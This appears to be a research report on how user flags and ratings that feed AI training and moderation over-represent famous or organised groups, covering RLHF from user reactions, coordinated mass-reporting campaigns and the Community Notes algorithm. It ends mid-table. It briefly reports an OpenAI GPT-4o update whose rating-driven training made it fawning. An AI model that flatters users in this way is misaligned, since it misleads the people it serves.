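# Popularity Skew in User Flags and Ratings of AI Systems

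## What are flags and ratings, and where can they become skewed?

Popularity skew is the tendency of user complaints to over-represent harms to people and groups who are well known, highly visible or well organised. It occurs when a group's share of all complaints exceeds its share of all harms because of the group's fame, visibility or organisation. It can arise wherever an organisation relies on the public to report trouble. It matters for AI systems such as chatbots because the companies that run them use users' complaints and reactions to train the systems, block harmful material and decide what to fix.

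Users send these companies two kinds of signal. A flag is a user's report that a piece of content or an AI output is harmful or breaks a rule. A rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user gives to an AI answer. The target of an output is the person or group it harms, who may not be the user. For example, a chatbot can invent a criminal record for a man who has never used it. In ChatGPT, tapping the thumbs-down leaves only a rating. To flag the answer, the user must then tap "Select an issue" and pick "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's help page on reporting content.

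### How a click reaches a model

Developers can use ratings to train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score answers. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect data on which answers people prefer and train the reward model on those data. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kind of answers that score highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, so a skewed reward model is one of several influences on how a chatbot behaves.

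In the usual version of RLHF, expert annotators follow written guidelines to compare answers they are given, whereas users choose whether to react at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used such reactions to train a chatbot. The team worked with the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message, which is similar to a thumbs-up. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The team built a dataset of a million examples, raised the proportion of hearts in it to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. They then used that score to train a chatbot, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgements. In a live test, the version that gave most weight to hearts received 28% more of them than the version that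 gave them none.

The set-up could skew the training data because it gave every answer without a heart the label zero. Users who disliked an answer and users who liked it but never press hearts produced the same label, so a missing heart was treated as a judgement.

Other companies use ratings too. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in a GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew within days. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user presses either thumb in its chatbot Claude, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train its models on it.

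Flags instead go towards safety classifiers, which are models that label inputs or outputs as harmful so that a company can block or review them. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, some of them fine-tuned, and each checks for a particular type of violation during the conversation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) presents them as one of two pillars, with user reports as the other. OpenAI's policy on transparency and content moderation, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, similarly combines automated detection, user reports and human review, with responses ranging from a warning to closing an account.

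It is harder to establish whether users' flags also train the classifiers. Anthropic may use conversations "flagged for safety review" to train models for its Safeguards team, but that phrase could refer to conversations flagged by automated detectors or by users, so it is unclear how much users contribute.

The last destination is incident monitoring, the collection and analysis of reports of harm from AI systems in use. Companies can do this with their own flags, but outsiders have to use other material. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Incident Database takes public submissions, that the OECD's monitor scrapes news headlines about AI from around the world, and that the entries are typically news events. A user who presses thumbs-down and tells nobody else will not appear in either.

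### What a flag leaves out

Most of what researchers know about flags comes from social media. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, called them "a thin form of communication". On Vine, a short-video service, users flagged a video with one click and could not give a reason or undo the flag. YouTube had the most detailed system, with menus, sub-menus and a 500-character box for explanation. Even there, users had little room to express how serious a problem was or to dispute the rule itself, and they could not flag a video as troubling but worth keeping.

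People who don't flag are even harder to interpret. Flags generally amount to a tiny fraction of views. A viewer who doesn't flag a video may approve of it, may find it offensive but not bother to flag it, or may think flagging is useless. In each case, the platform records only one more view.

Some flags have little to do with harm. Crawford and Gillespie mention pranks between friends and skirmishes between business rivals, and they open with a still from the soap opera *EastEnders* in which two men kiss. Facebook removed the image after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content, then restored it and apologised after public criticism. Mass reporting is coordinated flagging meant to get content or an account removed, whether or not it breaks a rule. It is one form of brigading, in which many accounts act together against one target. In Operation Smackdown, a campaign that began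 in 2007, bloggers who objected to pro-Muslim videos on YouTube gave their supporters step-by-step instructions for flagging the videos under "promotes terrorism" and announced each day's target on Twitter. Their supporters' flags looked the same as those from viewers who had found a video on their own and been alarmed by it.

A flag on a chatbot's answer can give a reviewer more context than a flag on other platforms, because the company can keep the conversation that led up to the answer. But a thumbs-down does not identify whom the answer harmed, or whether that person pressed the button. And if Meta's hearts are any guide, almost no chatbot users give feedback either.

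### Five stages between a harm and a response

Skew can enter at five stages: exposure, recognition of the harm, the decision to report, counting, and the company's response. The first three determine how many flags arrive.

Exposure is the number of people who see a harmful output and could flag it. A false story about a film star in a public feed may reach thousands of people, while the same story about a shopkeeper may reach only a handful. Exposure also rises when a group is often targeted, because its members see a lot of the harm aimed at them. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people, most from marginalised groups, who had recently flagged social media posts. One said that anyone who is queer, trans, a woman or a person of colour will regularly come across "really heinous comments".

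Next, the viewer has to recognise the harm. The interviewees mostly judged posts by their own conscience, and few had consulted the platforms' rules. That may work well enough for a slur, but a wrong drug dose or an invented court case looks like any other confident answer from a chatbot, and the user who asked may lack the knowledge to spot the error.

Next, a person decides whether to report what they saw. Friends and members of the same community had asked several interviewees to flag particular posts, and one man said he might do so without checking the post. Others had become more selective because platforms had ignored their earlier flags. One woman thought a post should be removed but didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as mere opinion. A group whose members ask one another for flags will presumably have a higher reporting rate, which is the probability that someone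 who sees a harm flags it. The interviews cannot show how much higher, because every interviewee was already a flagger.

Put together, these stages give a simple formula:

expected flags = harms × viewers per harm × reporting rate

Exposure is the number of viewers per harm. The reporting rate is the chance that a viewer recognises the harm multiplied by the chance that a viewer who recognises it reports it. In an example with invented numbers, Group B, which is large and obscure, suffers ten times as many harms as Group A, which is small and famous.

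| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Viewers per harm | 200 | 2 |
| Reporting rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected flags | 2,000 | 100 |
| Share of all harms | 9% | 91% |
| Share of all flags | 95% | 5% |
| Harms with at least one flag | about 866 | about 100 |

A company that ranked problems by flags would put nearly all its effort into a group with a tenth of the harm. Each harm to A produces two flags on average and each harm to B produces a hundredth of a flag, a ratio of 200 to 1. Exposure accounts for a factor of 100 and the reporting rate for a factor of 2. If A's viewers reported at B's rate of 0.5%, A would still have 1,000 of 1,100 flags, or 91%. If each harm to A had only two viewers, A would have 20 of 120 flags, or 17%. With these numbers, persuading B's viewers to report more would do far less than it might seem.

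Counting is the fourth stage, and here the obvious repair is to remove duplicates, so that an incident counts once however many people flag it. It hardly helps. If viewers decide independently, the chance that at least one of 200 people flags a harm to A is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. For a harm to B with two viewers it is 1 − 0.995², or about 1%. That leaves roughly 866 incidents against 100, and A still has 90% of the total. Removing duplicates trims the surplus flags on harms that the company already knows about, whereas B's trouble is the 9,900 harms that nobody flagged at all. (Independence is an assumption. If A's flags come in bursts around a few notorious cases, fewer of its incidents will have any flag, and removing duplicates will help more.)

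A company can also give some flags more weight than others. In 2014 YouTube announced a list of "super flaggers", individuals and organisations that could flag up to 20 videos at a time. A counter-terrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police was one of them. Crawford and Gillespie concluded that some flags are worth more than others, and complained that platforms don't disclose when and how a flag counts. OpenAI accepts reports from "trusted flaggers", which are designated organisations, but says it will review them against its policies like all other reports. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed would instead prioritise flags from celebrities and political leaders because they have large audiences, which would make popularity skew a matter of policy.

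The fifth stage is the response. OpenAI uses automated systems and trained staff to review reports about ChatGPT. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a test of this process in September 2025. Researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, reported 20 harmful answers through the company's web form and waited two weeks. They got one reply, which didn't identify the report it was about. The test used a single account, and OpenAI may have acted on reports it never answered. The researchers also didn't send the same reports from a famous person's account, so the test doesn't show whether OpenAI responds differently to famous users.

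An unequal response to flags could also affect who flags later. Several of Zhang's interviewees said that being ignored had made them less likely to flag again. If a company dealt first with the groups that send the most flags, the other groups would flag less often, and their share of flags would shrink further. This loop is inferred from what 25 social media users said about their own habits. The interviews did not measure it on any platform or in a chatbot.

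### Public feeds and private chats

The example above assumed that many people can see the same harm. They can on a public feed, where a post's popularity often determines how many people see it. For example, OpenAI ranks users' posts on its public feed, Explore, partly by the number of likes.

An ordinary conversation with a chatbot has one viewer, the user. When a bad answer could harm the user, as with bad medical advice, the user at least has a stake in its accuracy. When the answer harms a third party, it may go unreported. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant and the answer includes a fraud conviction that never happened. The user has no reason to doubt it, and the tenant never sees it. OpenAI offers a web form for reports and lets people report a conversation from its shared link, but a person has to know that an answer exists before reporting it. For this reason,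 Dai and colleagues allow reports from people other than a system's users, such as patients whose clinic uses an AI system to write up appointments or people whose loan applications an algorithm has assessed.

Fame has little effect inside such a conversation. Users may be more likely to notice a false claim about a president than one about a plumber, though that is a guess. Fame matters mostly once the answer spreads through shared screenshots, public posts and press coverage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users flag 1% of harmful answers inside the chat, whoever the target is, and that one harmful answer in 1,000 ends up on social media. If the target is famous, 100,000 people see the post and 0.1% of them complain, which averages 0.1 public complaints per harmful answer, ten times the rate of flags in the chat. If the target is unknown, only 100 people see the post, and the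 average falls to 0.0001. The flags inside the chat show no skew between the two targets, while the public complaints differ by a factor of 1,000, so the skew in a company's data depends heavily on which channel it monitors.

The closest to direct evidence from AI comes from Dai and colleagues, who studied how users' posts exposed fawning by the GPT-4o update. They point out that social media can only reveal problems that suit the medium. Fawning affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts, while a problem that affects few users may never fit into a popular post. Their argument is about kinds of problems. A natural inference is that it also applies to kinds of people, so that a lie about a celebrity would spread while one about a tenant would not.

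### Skew, error and frequent harm

Users sometimes flag harmless answers and overlook harmful ones. If they do so equally often for every group, the groups' shares of flags are still about right, and these errors matter less as the data grow. Collecting more data does not reduce popularity skew, however. With ten times as many harms and flags, Group A would still have 95% of the flags, and the company would only be more confident in a misleading figure.

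A high count of flags is not evidence of skew. If Group A had suffered 95% of the harms, it should have 95% of the flags. People who are heavily abused will send many flags, and a company that discounted those flags as over-represented would make the opposite mistake, undercounting the people it most needs to hear from. When a group is both famous and heavily abused, part of its share of flags is skew and part reflects real harm.

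To tell these cases apart, a company needs to know how many harms occurred, which the flags do not show. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance that a value is recorded depends on the value itself. Here, the analyst wants to know who was harmed, but who was harmed affects whether anyone reports it. Statistical methods can partly correct for this, but only with information or assumptions from outside the flags about how readily different people report harm or how much harm went unreported.

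## Who flags content, and do more visible harms draw more flags?

Researchers have surveyed people who flag posts on social media, tested in experiments what they flag, and counted which posts attract complaints. None of them observed users of an AI system, so their findings can inform us about chatbots only by analogy.

Many people have flagged content at least once, but few do so every time they see harm. *Social bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) cites a British survey in which 86% of social media users knew they could report content. Of those, 60%, or about half of all users, had done so. When Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked people about the last harmful content they had come across online, only 20% had reported it, so a minority decides which harms a platform learns about from its users.

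### The people who report

The most detailed account of that minority comes from Germany. For *Bystanders and Reporters*, Quint et al. (2026) surveyed people who had filed a report with REspect!, a civil society organisation that takes reports of potentially illegal posts and is the country's first "trusted flagger" under EU law. The survey link was in the automatic reply to each report, so the researchers knew that their respondents had reported something. Opponents of the portal attacked the survey, and the team discarded 156 fake responses, leaving 699 reporters. The team compared them with 1,353 German adults, recruited by quota to resemble the population.

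The two groups were similar in average age, at 47 for the reporters and 46 for the comparison sample, although the reporters clustered between 40 and 59. Among the reporters, 54% were men, 39% were women, and 7% gave another gender or preferred not to say. The reporters were more likely to have at least a bachelor's degree, at 45%, but the difference is exaggerated because the polling firm did not fill its quota of highly educated people.

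The gap in politics is much wider. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reporters clustered at the left end, while the comparison sample spread around the middle. In the previous year, 84% of the reporters had signed a petition and half had attended a protest, far more than in the comparison sample. They also gave more weight to protection from harmful speech, and less to free expression, than the public did. The size of the ideological gap is uncertain because the reporters' scale ran from "liberal" to "conservative" while the comparison sample's ran from "left" to "right", and in Germany "liberal" can also mean favouring free markets.

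Only 18% of these people had reported content aimed at them personally and 2% content aimed at someone they knew, whereas 39% had reported content about a group they didn't belong to. When Quint et al. asked what motivated them to report in general, 35% chose civic duty and 19% chose advocacy for a cause. So whether content gets reported depends partly on which strangers see it and whom they want to defend. Quint et al. recorded how the target was related to the reporter, so their data don't show which groups benefited from the reports.

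The reports are probably more skewed than the reporters. A small number of frequent reporters sent a disproportionate share of the submissions, and they were more politically alike than the other reporters. A platform that counts reports therefore counts each of these people many times.

The survey has serious limits. It covers one portal in one country, and each month only 5% to 11% of eligible people took part. Quint et al. expect that the most motivated and civically engaged were the most likely to answer. Respondents had also made an unusual effort to report content, mainly because they thought the platforms did too little about illegal content. About 5% of Germans have ever reported content through an outside organisation, compared with 34% who have reported something to a platform. Someone who taps a flag icon may be much less political than someone who looks for a portal and fills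 in its form.

An American experiment offers a partial check, because its participants came from a general survey panel. Feezell, Conroy and colleagues showed 2,500 people four short mock feeds and asked which posts they would report for breaking a platform's rules (*Who Gets Flagged?*, 2023). Each feed contained one inflammatory post, such as an insult to a member of Congress or a call for terrorists to be tortured. The researchers worded these posts to be provocative but within the usual rules.

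Flaggers leaned left here too, with Democrats more likely than Republicans to flag each of the four posts. Women flagged two of the posts more often than men, and older people flagged two more often than younger people. The team had not planned these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the main test. Still, the agreement on politics across two countries and two very different methods makes it less likely that the German result is specific to one portal. The results for sex conflict, since the majority at REspect! were men.

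The experiment mainly tested whether a writer's apparent race and gender affected how often people flagged a post. Names and photographs, assigned at random, made the writer appear to be a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman, and some participants saw no identifying details. None of this changed how often people flagged the posts, and participants did not go easier on writers of their own race or gender. The experiment did not vary the targets of the posts, such as the insulted member of Congress, so it did not test whether a better-known target would have drawn more flags.

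### Flagging for one's own side

Enock and colleagues did vary which party the comments targeted. In five preregistered experiments, Americans read comments under a news story and clicked a flag icon beside any that they found offensive and would normally report. Half of the 48 test comments were abusive and half were mildly critical. The wording was the same for both parties except for the group's name, so one participant might read that Democrats were "truly vermin in human form" and another that Republicans were. About half of the participants belonged to each party. In the first four experiments, each person saw comments about only one party, while in the fifth, each feed included comments about both.

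| Topic | Participants | Share of abuse flagged, own side | Share of abuse flagged, other side | Share of criticism flagged, own side | Share of criticism flagged, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 316 | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 316 | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 320 | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Women for and against abortion rights | 319 | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
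| The same, both sides in one feed | 310 | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Participants favoured their own side every time, and for abuse the gap was between 4 and 12 percentage points. In the first experiment, nearly all of that gap came from Republicans, who flagged 54.9% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse aimed at Democrats. Democrats flagged abuse of the two parties at nearly equal rates, 46.1% and 45.6%.

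People on both the left and the right flag this way. Believers and non-believers in human-made climate change both favoured their own camp. In the last experiment, supporters of abortion rights flagged 63.1% of abuse aimed at their own side and 56.8% of abuse aimed at the other, while opponents showed the bias only when the comments were critical. Democrats did not flag more than Republicans overall, although they had in *Who Gets Flagged?*. One possible reason is that the earlier posts stayed within the rules, which left much more room for disagreement about whether to report them than comments such as "Hang all Republican supporters" do.

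This bias may distort a company's data only slightly. Enock and colleagues found that flagging depended much more on whether a comment was abusive or merely critical than on whose side it attacked. They measured the strength of each effect with partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. It was between 0.77 and 0.82 for abuse and between 0.02 and 0.06 for the side attacked.

Own-side bias in flagging abuse is real, but its effect is small compared with that of a large difference in exposure. Participants were between 1.07 and 1.22 times as likely to flag abuse of their own side as abuse of the other. If two groups suffer equal amounts of abuse and supply equal numbers of viewers, their biases cancel out and abuse of each group draws half the flags. The skew is greatest when every viewer belongs to one group, and even then that group's share rises only to 54% at the rates in the first experiment,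 or 55% at those in the fourth. In the invented example of Groups A and B, a hundredfold difference in exposure gave most of the flags to a group with 9% of the harm.

Which party a comment targets matters more when the comment does no harm. Participants were four times as likely to flag mild criticism of their own party as the same criticism of the other party, and at least seven times as likely in the next three experiments. These flags were rare, but ordinary feeds presumably contain far more criticism than abuse. If only supporters of one party read 1,000 critical comments and 20 abusive ones about each party, then at the rates in the first experiment they would flag about 30 comments about their own party and 14 about the other. Comments about their party would draw 69% of the flags, and two-thirds of those flags would be on criticism. A company that counted each flag as a harm would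 conclude that their party was harmed twice as much as the other, even though both were harmed equally.

A chatbot's flag data could be distorted in a similar way if most of the users who flag answers support the same party. These users might flag an unflattering answer about their own party but not an equally unflattering one about the other. These experiments didn't involve chatbots, though, and people may react differently to criticism from a machine than from a stranger.

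The experiments were also unlike everyday scrolling. Participants were paid, knew to look for things to flag, and read every comment. They flagged about half of the abuse, compared with the 20% of people who told Ofcom they had reported the last harm they saw. Loyalty might have more influence on who flags when flagging interrupts what people are doing. But it might have less influence in the many real feeds that contain attacks on more than one group. In the fifth experiment, the gap for abuse shrank from 12 points to 4 when people saw that both sides were under attack.

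Enock and colleagues cite Coscia and Rossi's *Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging* (2020) for the point that people tend to report statements against their own politics as false, even when the statements are accurate. The paper's main result comes from a computer simulation in which users do not flag news from sources that share their leanings. The most neutral and accurate sources received the most flags, perhaps because a partisan outlet circulates mainly among people who agree with it, while a neutral outlet reaches both camps and can annoy either. Because the simulation assumes this bias, it is evidence about the consequences of partisan flagging but cannot show how common such flagging is. It shows how a modest preference in each user could combine with a wide audience to produce a badly misleading total.

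### Where the complaints pile up on X

Platforms rarely publish data on individual flags, so it is hard to check whether widely seen harms draw more of them. The best substitute is the public data from Community Notes, a fact-checking programme that Twitter, now X, launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes adding context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if enough raters who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful.

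Notes are an imperfect stand-in for flags, partly because writing one takes more effort than pressing a button. More importantly, the data describe the post's author, who is accused of misleading people, while popularity skew concerns the target, whom the post might not name. If a celebrity posts something false about a shopkeeper, many notes on that post would not show that famous targets get more attention.

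Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, counted 1,614,743 notes on 1,016,673 posts over the programme's first four years, an average of 1.6 per post. Most posts had only a few notes, but a small number drew far more. The record was 90, on an August 2023 post in which Donald Trump shared his police mugshot.

Requests for notes are closer to flags. Since July 2024, X has let any user with a verified phone number ask for a note on a post. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed the feature's first ten months in *Request a Note*. In that time, 1.7 million users made 5.9 million requests about 2.4 million posts. X alerted its most successful note writers only when a post had at least five requests. Just 6.3% of those posts reached that number, but they received 52.6% of all requests, an average of about 20 each, compared with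 about 1.2 for each of the others.

Some of this imbalance is inevitable, because the first group is the posts with the most requests. The threshold increases it, because nearly 2.3 million posts had one to four requests and none of those requests triggered an alert. A company that reviewed a problem only after several users had flagged it would create the same difficulty for harms that few people see, even if every viewer were equally willing to flag. Only one person sees each answer in a private chat, so no answer could reach a threshold of five unless the company first grouped similar complaints.

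Most of the posts that passed the threshold came from large accounts. Chuai and colleagues examined 98,685 of them, all in English, and found that the median author had about 327,000 followers. The mean was 6.8 million because a few very large accounts pulled it up. Large accounts have large audiences, so this pattern would be expected if people simply request notes on the posts they see. The team did not compare these accounts with those behind posts that drew no requests, so it is unclear how far requests lean towards large accounts beyond what audience size would explain.

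An earlier study, *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2023), found a similar pattern in the notes themselves. It compared two ways Twitter users corrected posts in 2021 and 2022, by writing notes or by replying with a link to a professional fact-check. Posts that received notes came from accounts with an average of 3.4 million followers, compared with 0.7 million for posts that received such replies. Only 0.9% of the posts in the study received both.

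Two groups of volunteers on one platform, at the same time, produced almost entirely separate lists of misleading posts. Professional fact-checkers are more likely than note writers to choose posts from less influential accounts, according to research that Mohammadi and colleagues review. A company that treated one of these lists as representative of all misinformation would badly misjudge how much of it came from famous people.

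A post can attract many notes without the public seeing any of them. X never displayed any of the 90 notes on Trump's mugshot post, because none earned the status of "helpful". Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 13.55% of posts with at least one note ever had a helpful one, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) shows that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024. Fame seems to make it harder for a note to be rated helpful. Among the posts studied by Chuai and colleagues, notes on posts by authors with more followers divided raters more and received lower helpfulness scores, which X uses to decide which notes to display. This was true even after the team controlled for the topic and for how misleading the post appeared to be. A famous person's post may attract more fans and opponents who disagree about any correction.

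This is a reason to be careful about inferring influence from volume. Unlike a simple count of complaints, the rule that X applies after notes are submitted can partly offset excess attention, but it can also hide a sound correction of a widely seen falsehood.

### Fame or audience?

The data from X do not show whether famous people draw more complaints only because more people see what happens to them, or also because fame makes each viewer more likely to flag. A company could in principle correct for the number of viewers by dividing flags by views, but this would leave some of the skew in place if fame also affects how likely each viewer is to flag.

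Pilarski and colleagues found that posts with notes came from accounts with five times as many followers as those behind posts with fact-checking replies, and had almost five times as many likes. The two differences are so similar that audience size alone could explain the pattern, though likes are only a rough guide to views.

The team also examined how quickly corrections arrived, using a statistical model that held reposts and replies constant. Notes appeared about 3.5% sooner for each standard deviation in the author's follower count, and fact-checking replies about 15% sooner. These are the data's closest estimates of the effect of fame at a fixed level of engagement, but they don't isolate it well, because an account with more followers can reach more people in the first hour, whatever its eventual number of reposts. The model also covers only posts that somebody corrected, so it leaves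 out obscure posts that nobody noticed.

Chuai and colleagues found that once a post had at least five requests, its author's follower count did not predict whether it received a note. Note writers may ignore fame, or the way posts entered the sample may have hidden a preference for large accounts. Posts from small accounts had to attract five requests from a small audience, so they may have been unusually blatant, which could have offset such a preference. Requests also prompted few of the notes. Posts took a median of 13.4 hours to collect five requests, by which time many already had a note, and the team estimates that only about 12% of the requested posts received a note because of the requests.

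There is some experimental evidence that the target's identity affects how people judge abuse. The psychologists Christopher Hand and Graham Scott showed participants abuse aimed at either celebrities or ordinary Twitter users, changing only the victims' names and profile pictures (University of Glasgow, *Celebrities are more protected from cyberabuse than ordinary people*, 2022). Participants regarded the abuse as more severe when the victim was a celebrity, which the researchers attribute in their paper, *Beautiful victims*, to a halo of attractiveness. This protection disappeared when the celebrity had first tweeted something negative, and celebrities then received more of the blame.

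Everyone in such an experiment sees the abuse, so the result separates the effect of fame from that of audience size, which the data from X cannot do. But Hand and Scott asked about severity and blame, and did not count flags. Participants in the experiments by Enock and colleagues flagged about half of the abuse and almost none of the criticism, so people do flag what strikes them as worse. If abuse of a celebrity seems worse than the same abuse of a stranger, viewers may flag it more often. The weak point in this inference is that abuse such as "Hang all supporters" and criticism such as "focus on the wrong issues" differ much more than the same insult aimed at two different people.

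More visible harms might instead draw fewer flags. A researcher's article in The Conversation, *Why is celebrity abuse on Twitter so bad?*, describes experiments in which people blamed celebrities for the abuse they received, and suggests that people find it hard to empathise with them. A viewer who thinks a film star should expect insults has little reason to report them. Large audiences may also discourage flagging. Research reviewed by Quint et al. suggests that people on big platforms often leave it to others to intervene. A viewer may assume that thousands of people have already flagged a notorious post, but not an attack on a neighbour that nobody else has seen.

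This would reduce the advantage of the famous but might not remove it. If 100 times as many people see a harm, the reporting rate would have to fall by a factor of 100 to cancel out the larger audience.

Cover, Henry and colleagues, in *Platform policy and online abuse*, analysed the policies of 31 platforms and describe a higher threshold for protecting public figures than for protecting everyday users. A platform may therefore receive many flags about abuse of a politician but uphold a smaller proportion of them than it would for an everyday user. The paper also notes that public figures suffer more online abuse than other people, so any extra flags about abuse of public figures partly reflect extra harm.

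It is well established that people who report content differ from the public, most clearly in their politics, and that people flag somewhat more readily on behalf of their own side. X's data also show that complaints are concentrated on a small share of posts, many of them from large accounts, which audience size could explain. Whether a target's fame makes each viewer more likely to flag is still conjecture, and it could instead make them less likely. The mock feed that Enock and colleagues built could test this with few changes. Researchers could show the same false or abusive comment to equal numbers of people, with a film star's name in half of the copies and an unknown person's in the rest, and count the flags. The same test with a chatbot's answers in place of the comments would provide the missing direct evidence on AI.

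## How far can an organised minority bend flags and ratings?

Participants in the flagging experiments each decided alone what to report, but on real platforms some groups coordinate and can send many flags about a harmless post. Researchers' and journalists' evidence about such groups comes from social media, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy.

E47, a Vietnamese Facebook group, had more than 3,400 members. If a tenth of them had reported the same harmless post, it would have received about 340 flags. A harmful post flagged by 1% of ordinary viewers would need 34,000 viewers to receive as many. These reporting rates are hypothetical, but they show how a small group can produce as many flags as a much larger audience by reporting at a higher rate.

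### Campaigns to silence critics

Members of the Facebook group E47 reported dissident writers, independent journalists and an exiled blogger to the platform. The Intercept's *Facebook Lets Vietnam's Cyberarmy Target Dissidents, Rejecting a Celebrity's Plea* (2020) describes police and military officers among the most active members, and editors from two news outlets among the administrators. The Intercept could not establish whether the state ran the group. Facebook removed E47 in July 2021. A source at the company linked it to groups run by Force 47, an army unit that defends the government online, according to *Influencer army wages information warfare on Facebook* (2021), a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail.

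In December 2021 Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed another Vietnamese network, which BusinessWorld describes as separate from E47. According to Gleicher in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, the network's members had sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against individual activists and government critics. Meta's announcement did not name the organisers.

Some of the people they reported did lose their accounts. The activist Nguyen Van Dai said that false reports led to five suspensions in 2021, each lasting about a month (Radio Free Asia, *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*). Facebook locked the page of a dissident writers' association soon after E47 members reported it. The page returned months later, but the association moved to another website after repeated penalties. Facebook also withdrew a fast-loading feature from Luat Khoa,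 an independent news outlet that E47 had singled out. Its editors told The Intercept that traffic to their page had since fallen by more than half. In an earlier wave of reports, Vietnamese activists knew of at least 100 suspended accounts, according to *Vietnam* by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19.

These accounts show that suspensions followed campaigns, but not that the campaigns caused them. Facebook had also agreed, under pressure from the Vietnamese government, to restrict more political content there. Failed campaigns leave little trace, because neither the organisers nor the people they reported have much reason to talk about them.

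The Pakistani case is better documented, but it shows even less clearly whether the reporting succeeded. In August 2020 Facebook suspended a network of 103 pages, 78 groups and hundreds of accounts, which it attributed to individuals in Pakistan. *Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald and colleagues, 2020) examined part of the network for the Stanford Internet Observatory. The network's leaders chose accounts to report in small private groups, then asked larger groups to join in. They targeted people they considered critical of Islam, the government or the army, and members of the Ahmadi religious minority. The ordinary participants seem to have been unpaid and to have acted out of patriotism and faith.

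The network boasted of more than 200 successes. The team found 208 reported profiles that were no longer online, but could not tell whether the reports were the reason, since many appeared to have broken Facebook's rule against deliberately insulting fake names. The study's experts on Pakistan recognised none of the 208. Two better-known accounts that the network had reported, belonging to a prominent human rights activist and an Ahmadi association, were still live. This could be because Facebook takes more care over well-known people, or because they break fewer rules.

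A large following did not protect the archivists in Bangladesh who collect videos of human rights violations from the July 2024 uprising. Some of their material is evidence before the country's International Crimes Tribunal. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists' pages through false copyright claims* reports that in February 2026 Meta suspended the main page of the July Revolutionary Alliance, which had about 547,000 followers. Another group, The Red July, lost pages with about 300,000 and 125,000 followers. A Facebook page called Network-71 had announced that it would remove The Red July's content and later took credit for doing so. It is unclear who runs such pages, but the archivists say the people threatening them are aligned with politicians connected to the trials.

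The archivists did not own everything they posted, but the people who complained apparently didn't own it either. People named on complaints told the Alliance they hadn't sent them. After several appeals, Meta restored the Alliance's backup page, which it had also suspended.

The archivists lost their pages after about seven complaints against the Alliance's posts and between eight and ten against The Red July, whereas the Vietnamese network sent hundreds or thousands of complaints against one person. How many people a campaign needs therefore depends heavily on how carefully a company checks each complaint, and a few people can mislead a company that removes content without verifying their claims.

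Meta prohibits people from working together to get content "incorrectly taken down". A hundred friends who all report a real threat don't violate this policy. But to distinguish them from E47, Meta must already know whether the content breaks a rule, which is what the flags were meant to establish.

### How Community Notes rewards agreement

A platform can make such campaigns harder by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree, as X does with Community Notes, instead of counting complaints. The algorithm records each rating of a note as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give its core as a formula for predicting how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

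predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, i_u is the leniency of this rater, and i_n is the helpfulness of this note. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm predicts a better rating when both fall on the same side of zero, because their product is then positive, and a worse one when they fall on opposite sides.

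The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without labels for left or right. It adjusts all the terms until its predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible, which places raters who regularly disagree far apart on the scale. A penalty discourages large values, and it is five times heavier for leniency and helpfulness than for viewpoint. The algorithm therefore tends to attribute a note's good ratings to a shared viewpoint when that can explain them, and the note's helpfulness score rises only if people on both sides liked it.

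X shows a note to the public if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The algorithm also discards the ratings of anyone who agrees with its verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. (The live system has further rules, but these are the central ones.)

Suppose 1,000 equally lenient raters belong to two camps, with 900 at +1 on the scale and 100 at −1. Let μ be 0.17, the algorithm's estimate from X's data, and ignore the penalty. A note's helpfulness is then the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.17, and its viewpoint is half the difference between those rates.

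| Note | Approval in the large camp | Approval in the small camp | Approval overall | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Does X show it? |
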